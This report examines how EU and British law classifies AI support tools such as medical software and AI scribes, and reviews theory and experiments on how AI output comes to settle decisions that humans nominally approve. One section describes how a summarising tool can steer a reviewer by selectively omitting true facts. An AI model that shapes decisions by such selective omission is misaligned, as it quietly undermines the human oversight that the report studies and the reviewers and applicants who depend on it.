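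The AI Act applies to devices through Article 6(1), which is separate from the list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission, an AI system is high-risk under this provision if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The AI Act uses the result from device law instead of assessing the product's risk again.

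AI software in class IIa or above needs assessment by a notified body and is therefore high-risk under the AI Act. Class I software is not high-risk unless it also has a listed use, such as triage of emergency patients. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) names the end of notified-body assessment as the main benefit of a lower class. Covington's *European Commission announces long-awaited proposal to simplify EU medical device regulations* (2025) adds that a larger class I could reduce the number of devices under the AI Act. A change to a single rule would end both the notified-body assessment of the hay fever program and its AI Act duties.

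The filter does not apply on this route, so a manufacturer of class IIa software cannot argue that the software only prepares the doctor's assessment. But a class I manufacturer is in some ways better off than a provider that relies on the filter, because its software is not high-risk on this route and it has no exemption to document or register.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would go further by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products under Section A must meet the Act's full high-risk requirements, while only a few of its articles apply to Section B, and none of these cover risk management or human oversight. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) notes that AI devices might then no longer be subject to the high-risk requirements. This would hold even for class III software that diagnoses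 strokes, so a device's class would no longer affect most AI Act duties. Device law would still apply, including its rules on clinical evidence and notified bodies, but it was not written to cover every risk the AI Act addresses, such as discrimination. Al-Faruque's *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (2026) reports experts at a February conference saying that the changes could delay the AI Act's application to devices.

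The AI omnibus of July 2026 was more cautious. It appears to have left devices in Section A, but it lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law in that section already gives equivalent protection. These limits must not reduce the level of protection. A manufacturer might, for example, be spared a second risk-management procedure but would still have to meet any AI Act requirement that device law lacks.

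The omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", so that functions that serve only user assistance, efficiency or convenience do not count as safety functions. This helps makers of scanners with a built-in AI assistant, but not the vendor of the gentamicin warning, because that software is itself the regulated product rather than a component of one. Finally, the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

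### AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation and writes the clinical notes. It can also use the recording to produce a summary, a referral letter, billing codes or a suggested diagnosis, and a vendor can add each of these in a software update. A patient might come about a painful knee and mention on the way out that climbing stairs makes his chest feel tight.

A faithful transcript contains the remark along with everything else that was said, so the doctor can find it there. The Coordination Group lists speech-to-text among communication systems, which normally fall outside medical device law.

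A summary may leave the remark out. Under the general test, software that modifies medical information can be a device if the modification has a medical purpose. Clinical notes exist mainly so that someone can treat the patient later, and a colleague who sees the man next month will probably read the summary and not the transcript. A vendor can reply that the purpose is to save typing, and hospital secretaries have summarised dictation for decades without anyone treating them as part of the diagnosis. The argument for device status is stronger than the vendor's once the notes replace the doctor's own record, and it strengthens further as doctors stop writing their own.

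In the EU, a summary tool that counts as a medical device probably falls into class IIa, because it provides information for decisions about treatment. The vendor then needs a notified body to assess it and will eventually have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the tool's purpose is administrative, neither requirement applies. There are almost no intermediate obligations, so vendors have a strong reason to describe summaries as administrative.

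Software that proposes billing codes is also hard to classify. Invoicing is not a medical purpose, so a program that turns the doctor's written diagnosis into a billing code is probably outside device law. But if the scribe transcribes "tight chest" and proposes the code for angina before the doctor has reached any diagnosis, it has suggested one. Other software may later issue warnings based on that code.

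An AI scribe that openly suggests diagnoses is a medical device. In its 2025 draft, the Coordination Group gives the similar example of a software extension that detects dementia and runs on an ordinary voice recorder. Only the extension is regulated.

### Scribes in Britain

Great Britain never adopted Rule 11. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the older EU directives, including the one the Court of Justice interpreted in Snitem, and they leave much more decision software in class I than Rule 11 does. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so a new Rule 11 would apply there too. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices throughout the United Kingdom, usually regards decision-support software as a device when the software applies automated reasoning to a patient's data.

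Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a product that only produces a transcript, which the user can check quickly, is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. NHS England expects summarising products to have at least class I status, and products that generate diagnoses or management plans to have at least class IIa.

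This settles a question that EU guidance leaves to the general test, and Britain could do so with little burden on vendors. The maker of a class I scribe assesses its own product and registers it with the MHRA, and Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act to add further duties. Treating a summary as a device therefore gives the regulator a register and the power to act, but it doesn't require an independent examination before doctors start using the product.

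Enforcement has come mainly from the NHS as a buyer. In June 2025 NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned NHS organisations that non-compliant scribes were in wide use and told them they could be liable for the consequences. The MHRA does not appear to have publicly forced a scribe off the market. In January 2026 NHS England opened a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify their own compliance.

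## Theory of how a supporting tool can settle a decision

A doctor who signs an AI scribe's summary is responsible for the note, but the software has chosen which of the patient's remarks the next doctor will read. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe this gap in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where formal authority is the right to decide and real authority is effective control over the decision. One of their examples is top executives who "rubber-stamp" the projects their divisions send up.

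In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among projects that look the same until someone investigates. If the boss finds out what the projects are worth, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends the one he prefers, and she sensibly accepts it because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

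How hard the superior investigates depends on how good her subordinate is. Her gain from knowing the answer herself is B × (1 − αe), where B is the value to her of her preferred project, e is the probability that the subordinate finds out what the projects are worth, and α is the fraction of B she can expect from the project he prefers. Suppose B is 100. If he succeeds half the time and his choices are worth half as much to her as her own, knowing the answer gains her 75. If both figures rise to 90%, it gains her 19. She can still overrule him, but she has much less reason to learn enough to do so. Overload and urgency also discourage her from investigating, because they make it harder.

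This model fits software imperfectly, because a program has no career to advance and does not lose initiative when a manager interferes. The argument about information still applies. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval.

According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is substantive when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. Data protection law requires much the same under the name of meaningful human involvement. But the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model could meet all of these conditions and still approve most proposals without examining them, because doing so is not worth her time.

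### Selection before anyone looks

A firm receives 1,000 applications for five posts. Its tool shortlists 50 people, and a recruiter reads those 50 files carefully and hires five. The recruiter has chosen everyone who got a job, but the firm has also rejected 995 people, and nobody there looked at the applications of 950 of them.

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), the British scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examine what Article 22 of the GDPR means for decisions made in several stages. They point out that human input can be adequate in general while some people get none, as happens to the 950. It is also unclear which stage counts as the decision. An automated early stage can rule out an outcome whatever a person does later, and focusing on the final step distracts from that. They add that a stage may be significant because of what it could do to anyone, or only because of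 what it actually does to someone. The screening could keep any applicant from getting the job, but most of the 950 would not have got it anyway.

In a 2022 review of the article for Jotwell, Mireille Hildebrandt considered the neglect of earlier stages perhaps the most significant of these problems, because those stages shape the choices left to the final decision-maker. Binns and Veale doubted that courts could find clear and consistent answers. The SCHUFA ruling has since given part of an answer by holding that an earlier step can itself be the decision. The Court also looked at what banks do with applicants whose scores are insufficient, rather than with borrowers in general, and those applicants are the right comparison for the 950.

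Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, now applies the point about subsets to recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who studies candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button, and requires human involvement for every candidate.

A shortlist can still lead to a better choice. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that passes some items from a set to a person, who picks one. If the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and rank the items independently, the person picks the best item from a shortlist of two more often than either would alone. If the person's ranking drifts toward the order in which the algorithm presents the items, the benefit disappears and the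 joint result is always worse, which is a reason to show recruiters an unordered set. However, the paper measures only whether the best item is picked, so it gives no weight to the people the algorithm leaves out.

A more accurate tool does not return any of those people to the recruiter either. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants are excellent. A tool with an 80% chance of shortlisting each of them shortlists 16 on average, and one with a 95% chance shortlists 19. The better tool wrongly drops one excellent applicant instead of four, but the firm still rejects 950 people without a human reviewing them.

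The override rate is misleading here. If the firm counts the shortlist as the tool's recommendation, a recruiter who rejects 45 of the 50 people on it appears to overrule the tool 90% of the time.

### True facts, chosen by someone else

A recruiter who opens every file may still depend on the tool if the tool determines what the file contains. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how far a choice of true facts can move a reader.

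The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he establishes the truth every time, she convicts 30% of defendants. The investigation that gets him the most convictions produces an incriminating result for all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent.

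Among 100 defendants, the 30 guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent get the incriminating result. A judge who sees that result knows that half of these people are guilty, which is just enough to convict, so she convicts all 60. Nobody has lied to her, and she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She is right about 70 defendants, the same number as if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. The investigation has not made her more accurate, but she convicts twice as many people as she would have if she had known the full truth.

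This has limits. The judge's beliefs have to average out to the 30% she started with, so if she convicted only when 90% sure, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions. The example also assumes that he fixes his method in advance, cannot suppress a result he dislikes, and is the judge's only source of information.

A summary can work in the same way. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are suitable, and the recruiter interviews anyone who is at least as likely to be suitable as not. The tool summarises every CV in true sentences, but for 30 of the unsuitable applicants it leaves out the detail that shows they are unsuitable, such as an expired forklift licence. The recruiter then interviews 60 people, half of whom are suitable. These summaries add nothing to the CVs, so they have none of the faults that the European Commission names for asylum interviews.

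Summarising software has no prosecutor's motive, though its vendor might, for example if it earns a fee for each placement. Without a motive, the omissions would probably be less lopsided, but they would still determine what the recruiter believes. Real readers may be easier to persuade than the judge. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies the persuasion model to algorithms that choose which facts a person sees, and distinguishes sophisticated readers from naive ones. A sophisticated recruiter allows for what the software tends to leave out, while a naive one who reads a summary with no mention of an expired licence assumes the licence is valid.

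Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that whatever a sender can achieve by choosing which facts to show, he can achieve equally well with a bare recommendation that the receiver always follows. This bears on the exemptions because European lawmakers and regulators put a good deal of weight on the difference between supplying information and recommending an action, but in the model both can lead to the same decisions. The difference matters more in practice, because a recruiter who sees facts can combine them with something she knows from elsewhere, though this doesn't help a recruiter who knows nothing else about the applicant.

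### Deferring to the more accurate judge

A tool that selects or summarises information can settle a decision by limiting what the reviewer sees. A tool can also settle the decision when the reviewer sees everything and forms her own view first.

Suppose the question has two possible answers, such as whether an applicant meets the requirements of the job. Before she sees the tool's answer, the reviewer is right 80% of the time. Assume that her errors and the tool's are independent, that the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, and that she cannot tell which of her own answers are more likely to be wrong.

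If the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the tool 75%, they disagree in 35 cases out of 100. The tool is right in 15 of those (43%) and the reviewer in 20, so she should keep to her own view. If the tool is right 90% of the time, they disagree in 26 cases, and the tool is right in 18 of them (69%). A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should then follow the tool every time, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 90%.

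Once the tool is more than 80% accurate, and so more accurate than she is, her opinion no longer affects any outcome, though she still reads each file and signs each decision. The tool's label and the firm's procedure have not changed, and she has done nothing wrong, but her override rate has fallen from 35% to zero.

The 69% figure assumes that the two parties' errors are independent. Overlap between their errors would change the figure, but with any amount of overlap, the more accurate party is still right in more than half of the disagreements on a two-answer question.

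The assumption about shaky answers matters far more. Suppose the reviewer is right 95% of the time in the half of cases where she feels sure and 65% in the rest, which still averages 80%. If the tool is right 90% of the time in both halves, she should keep her view when she feels sure and follow the tool otherwise. She is then right 92.5% of the time, more often than the tool, and overrides it in 7% of cases. But once the tool is right more than 95% of the time, she should follow it even when she feels sure. Knowing her own strengths therefore only delays the point at which her judgement stops affecting decisions.

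*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how well a reviewer must tell good advice from bad. For this reviewer and a tool that is right 90% of the time, the formula implies that her overrides improve the result only if she is more than 2.25 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice when she and the tool disagree. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the threshold is about 25 times, which few people could reach without evidence the tool lacks.

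The philosophical paper *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's output as one reason to weigh with all their other evidence, rather than as a replacement for their judgement. On this view, human oversight rests partly on good reasoning and not only on ethics. This is persuasive for a doctor who has examined the patient, but a recruiter who has only the CV that the tool has already processed will usually reach the tool's answer even after weighing everything.

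### What a check is worth

Most reviewers see the tool's answer before working through the case themselves, and then decide whether to check it. The expected value of a check is the probability that the answer is wrong, times the share of errors that a check catches, times the harm an error causes.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of a tool's errors when they check its output, and each uncaught error leads to 500 minutes of extra work. If the tool is right 90% of the time, a check prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = 40 minutes of extra work. At 99% accuracy, it prevents 4 minutes. If opening and reading the file takes six minutes, checking saves time at 90% accuracy but not at 99%. A reviewer trying to save time would stop checking once the tool is right more than 98.5% of the time.

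This calculation assumes that the reviewer knows how accurate the tool is, that every case is equally likely to contain an error, that checks never introduce new mistakes, and that the reviewer bears the consequences of the errors she misses. Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reasoned similarly, adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI.

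Relaxing the assumptions often lowers the value of a check further. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. The catch rate may therefore fall as the tool improves and its errors become rarer. If the catch rate falls to 50%, a check is worth 2.5 minutes when the tool is 99% accurate.

The incentive to check a tool's output also depends on who its errors harm. An applicant whom the firm wrongly rejects misses out on a job and rarely learns why, while the firm hires someone else. Because the mistake does the recruiter almost no harm, the recruiter may gain close to nothing from checking, however accurate the tool is.

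An employer who pays for vigilance according to the accuracy of the finished work has to pay more as the tool improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends a result by Bastani and Cachon on this kind of pay. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one divided by the tool's error rate, so the minimum rises tenfold when errors fall from 10% to 1%. Under more elaborate rules based on accuracy, the payment may grow more slowly, but it still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

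As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant some wrong outputs, for which it knows the right answers, and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her effort then depends on the number of planted errors and the size of the bonus, whatever the tool's natural error rate. For example, a firm could hide a few strong applicants among the tool's rejections. The planted cases have to look like natural ones, and someone has to establish the right answers in advance.

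*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also finds, in a model, that rewarding verification directly can reduce harmful over-delegation, although the effect varies with the worker's abilities.

The reviewer's own skill may not last either. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as gaining skill when they deal with the AI's failures and losing it on cases they leave to the AI. Suppose dealing with one failure builds ten times as much skill as leaving one case to the AI erodes. To keep her skill, a person then has to engage with half of all cases if the AI fails on 10% of them, and with 91% if it fails on 1%. As the reviewer's accuracy drops from 80% towards 70%, a tool that she was right to overrule becomes one she should follow.

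### Why better tools might strengthen review

The strength of these arguments depends on how the tool improves. Greater accuracy alone makes checking less worthwhile, but a better tool may also make checking easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide to supervising AI that writes software, cites findings that people engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. If each statement in a CV summary links to the passage it came from, a check might take one minute instead of six, and checking would again be worthwhile at 99% accuracy.

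Links do not reveal omissions, though. Citations can also mislead, because some users take their mere presence as a sign of accuracy, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). In one user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a clearer interface helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

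A tool that flags its doubtful cases offers more than one that doesn't. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes conformal prediction, in which the software returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them.

Suppose a tool makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and flags 50 cases, which include eight of the errors. With the earlier figures, checking a flagged case is worth 64 minutes and checking an unflagged one about 50 seconds. Flagging therefore directs human attention to where it is most useful, which is much better than having a tired person skim everything. But it also leaves nobody a reason to open the other 950 cases, and a more accurate model would presumably flag fewer.

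Better tools could also free time for careful review. *Human and Machine*, by Boyacı and colleagues, models a person with limited attention who receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. In the model, the machine always improves overall accuracy, although it can increase some kinds of error, such as false positives. It also leads people to think harder when they are most pressed for time.

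But people may spend the time a tool saves on something else. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, she spends less effort on each project as the AI improves and uses the time saved to complete more projects, so total output rises. If she overrates it, she withdraws so much effort that a better AI can reduce total output over some range. If she underrates it, she checks too much and gains more slowly. An employer might foresee that workers will put less effort into each project. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes research in which a manager resists delegating to a more accurate AI because delegation would weaken the staff's incentive to use their judgement.

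Liability counters this by increasing the reviewer's loss from an error. For a check to stay worth 40 minutes of the reviewer's time when accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the loss from an uncaught error has to rise from the equivalent of 500 minutes to 5,000. A malpractice claim could easily cost a doctor that much. Liability therefore works fairly well where someone can trace the harm to a signature, as with a wrong prescription, but poorly for shortlists, where the person harmed rarely has the evidence to complain.

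According to the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024), people also distrust machines however well they perform, and reject more of a machine's output with each mistake they notice. People who distrust a machine can still use good judgement. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that child-welfare screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong.

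### Competing predictions about override rates

The calculations above give override rates that researchers can compare with real ones. In the table, careful reviewers catch 80% of the tool's errors and leave its correct outputs alone. Deferring reviewers are right 80% of the time and follow either their own judgment or the tool's, whichever is more accurate. Cost-conscious reviewers need six minutes for a check and are otherwise like the careful ones.

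| Tool's accuracy | Careful reviewers override | Deferring reviewers override | Cost-conscious reviewers override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

The override rate falls in every column, even for the careful reviewers. At 99% accuracy, the careful reviewer and the one who never looks differ by only eight overrides in 1,000 cases. The shape of the decline is more informative than the fact that it occurs. Overrides should fall in proportion to the tool's errors if reviewers check carefully, but drop suddenly at some level of accuracy if reviewers defer to the tool or are put off by the effort of checking. Reviewers in real organisations differ in skill and workload, so the sudden drop would probably become a more gradual decline that is still steeper than the fall in errors.

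If reviewers distrust a tool, we would expect them to keep overriding it often even as its errors disappear. That would keep people involved but do little for the quality of decisions. If reviewers override 20% of the outputs of a tool that is right 99% of the time, at least 19 in every 20 overrides replace a correct answer.

Experience would not necessarily correct them either. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models a decision-maker who learns whether the machine was right only when she acts on the case, as a doctor does by ordering a biopsy. She may keep overruling a better machine from time to time forever, or wrongly come to believe that the machine is better than she is. Recruiters have the same problem, because they never see how well the people they rejected would have done the job.

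The two sides differ most clearly in their predictions about the share of wrong outputs that people override. This share should hold steady or rise as accuracy improves if better tools support review, and fall towards zero if they displace it. Experimenters can measure it by planting wrong outputs, but an employer cannot measure it from staff clicks alone.

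## Experiments on how AI output changes human decisions

Researchers can estimate a tool's influence on decisions by giving the tool to some people and not to others. Most experiments have tested recommendations. Fewer have tested summaries and drafts, which are more likely to qualify for an exemption.

### Recommendations and ratings

Participants in a University of Washington study of biased hiring advice closely followed the recommendations of a simulated AI tool. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 American adults screen CVs online for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers varied how strongly the tool favoured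 one group.

Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. For well-paid jobs, they picked a mostly white group 90% of the time when the tool recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white ones. When the researchers tested a milder bias modelled on real language models, the tool favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%.

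The design made the tool easy to follow, because the good candidates were equally qualified and participants lost nothing by accepting a recommendation. Anyone who chose both recommended white candidates also ended up with a mostly white group, whoever they chose third. The experiment measures how a tool affects close calls, not whether people would pass over a strong candidate for a weak one. But a recruiter with forty adequate applicants for one post makes many close calls. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

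Reviewers can do much better when they can check an AI tool's output quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a program for reviewing creditors' requests to Los Angeles courts for judgment against debtors who never responded to the claim. The program, which runs on GPT-4.1, marks each of seven legal requirements as satisfied or not and highlights the supporting passage in the file. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the program and some without.

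Students with the program judged the average requirement 5.3 percentage points more accurately and 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few errors that unaided students avoided. They also did slightly better than the program alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The files run to about 55 pages, so checking a highlighted payment date is much quicker than finding it. However, the students had ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys spend about four.

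*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested AI as an interviewer in a field experiment with real applicants. Recruiters received a report on an AI-led interview as well as the CV. Candidates shortlisted using both passed a later interview with a human 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from CVs alone. The human interviewers did not know how each candidate had been shortlisted. The margins of error are wide, and two of the researchers have ties to micro1, a recruitment company.

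In a much larger trial by Jabarian and Henkel, a firm randomly assigned 67,056 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports that the AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. The AI only gathered information, while human recruiters evaluated the applicants and made every hiring decision. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a tool has little influence as long as a person decides.

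### Summaries

Summaries can move opinions on public issues. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results, some with an AI summary at the top. The researchers wrote versions that stressed either the benefits or the harms of the topic. Readers' attitudes, intentions and support for policies moved towards the side the summary took.

Those readers were forming a view on a public debate, whereas a caseworker with a file has different duties and more to read. The experiment also used deliberately slanted summaries. Ordinary summaries are slanted less often, but some still are. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that language models changed the sentiment of the source text in about 22% of cases and gave too much weight to its beginning in about 6%. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi,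 2025) compared news summaries by 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often framed the story more, especially on science and public health.

These measurements cover texts, not how readers respond to them. A shift in tone could be harmless if the reader opens the source, but *First Impressions* (2026) cites research finding that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it.

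Checking a summary is also harder than checking a single fact. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI answers about a document were correct. Some had only the document, some also had relevant passages from it, and others had an explanation written by a language model. Both aids saved time without reducing accuracy overall. When the answer was a list or a summary, however, people with either aid were somewhat less accurate than people with the document alone. This may be because the passages show where a statement came from but not what the summary left out.

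Summaries may not save much time. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI summaries or highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting is also easier to defend as a preparatory tool because it leaves the whole text in front of the reader.

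None of these experiments shows whether the "neutral summaries" that the European Commission would exempt in asylum cases are neutral in their effect on decisions. It appears that no one has tested this directly by giving officials the same interview with different accurate summaries, some of which omit one relevant remark, and comparing their decisions.

### Drafts

The largest trial of AI drafting in a public institution took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built for these courts, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and generic training on technology and law. The third received only the generic training. Judges with the targeted training were more likely to adopt the tool.

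According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, most of the productivity gains disappeared when judges weren't trained. Judges asked JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own in about a fifth of requests. Training made them more likely to decide the case themselves and use JudgeGPT only to write up their reasons.

This is fairly good evidence that a drafting tool can stay in a supporting role, because the judges were doing their real jobs. But a request for help with wording doesn't show what the judge accepted. An assistant asked to write up a judge's reasons may add an argument the judge had not considered, and the judge may sign it. A fifth of requests is also a lot of delegated reasoning for a tool that ran on GPT-4, since newer models write more convincing judgments.

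Other drafting experiments provide less evidence. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments in 2024, and access to GPT-4 made them much faster with little or no change in quality. In a hiring experiment by Takano (2026), human checkpoints reduced unsupported claims in AI-written CVs but did not remove every subtle error. None of these studies gave people drafts with opposite conclusions for the same case, which would measure how often a draft changes the reader's mind.

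### Better tools and weaker tools

Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is a major source of the claim that better AI makes people check less. Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known.

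Dell'Acqua had some recruiters work alone and gave others a tool that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Dell'Acqua told the second group how accurate their tool was, describing the perfect one as "almost always correct". The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the results come from the remaining 32.

| Tool | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
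|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, while those with the 75% tool spent ten seconds longer. The experiment therefore shows that a mediocre tool made people work harder, which is a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests.

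The accuracy result is weaker still. The two groups with imperfect tools differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua found a larger gap on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better tool more warmly, so recruiters may have reacted to the praise rather than the accuracy.

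Collins's more basic objection is that recruiters using the 85% tool were right only 74% of the time, when they would have been right 85% of the time by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters overrode even the perfect tool in 15% of cases. Psychologists have described this distrust of algorithms for decades, and here it appeared alongside the reduced effort that the paper is known for.

Dell'Acqua's figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong outputs that people override, the measure on which the competing predictions differ most. Of every 100 recommendations from the 85% tool, 15 are wrong. The recruiters overrode 26 of the 100 and were right in about 74 cases overall. For both figures to hold, nearly 8 of the overrides must have corrected a wrong recommendation and just over 18 must have replaced a right one. The recruiters therefore rejected about half of the wrong recommendations.

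By the same calculation, people using the 75% tool rejected about 24 of 25 wrong recommendations. That is implausibly good for people who are only 72% accurate on their own, so at least one of the reported averages is probably slightly off. We would expect the share of wrong recommendations rejected to drop like this, from nearly all to about half, if better tools displace review, but this is one estimate from one experiment.

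*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) gives a more favourable picture. It analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%.

GPT-4o improved people's results by 24 percentage points on average and the smaller model by 16, although the margins of error overlap. People gained even from a model that was worse than they were, and on questions that the AI could not answer alone. The better model did not make the pair worse, which is possible under Dell'Acqua's theory. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people changed a right answer to a wrong one on about 12% of questions with the smaller model and 9% with GPT-4o. That drop is smaller than one might expect,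 since GPT-4o made fewer than half as many errors. People may have found its errors more convincing, but the estimates also include answers that changed by chance.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older dataset, in which 1,621 people received a fixed AI answer with an explanation and could not reply. They gained when the AI was right, but did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong. The two datasets used different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of conversation. But the older data are closer to how many supporting tools in offices work, since those tools give a fixed score or label.

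*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) suggests why a more capable AI can reduce a team's accuracy. A recruiter and a program often read the same CV, and if the program agrees with her, she may treat its answer as a second opinion even though it rests on evidence she has already used. A stronger program then gives her more evidence to count twice. The paper's estimates put GPT-4o in the range where the AI alone is more accurate than the team, whereas Riedl and Weidmann found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone.

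The broader record favours the first of these views. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone, though they could still do much better than the person alone. Some teams do beat their best member. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz players answered just over a third of the questions correctly on their own and 81.7% when working with two AI systems, which was more than the better AI on each team would have scored alone. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers, so the players contributed mostly by choosing which AI to believe.

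GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024. Experiments that compare a strong model with a weak one have not yet tested the models that vendors now sell.

### Doctors and wrong advice

The best-known experiment on wrong medical advice before language models was a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82% and 46%.

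The first large trial with a language model found the opposite problem, that physicians gained almost nothing from the good advice available to them. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group.

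Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

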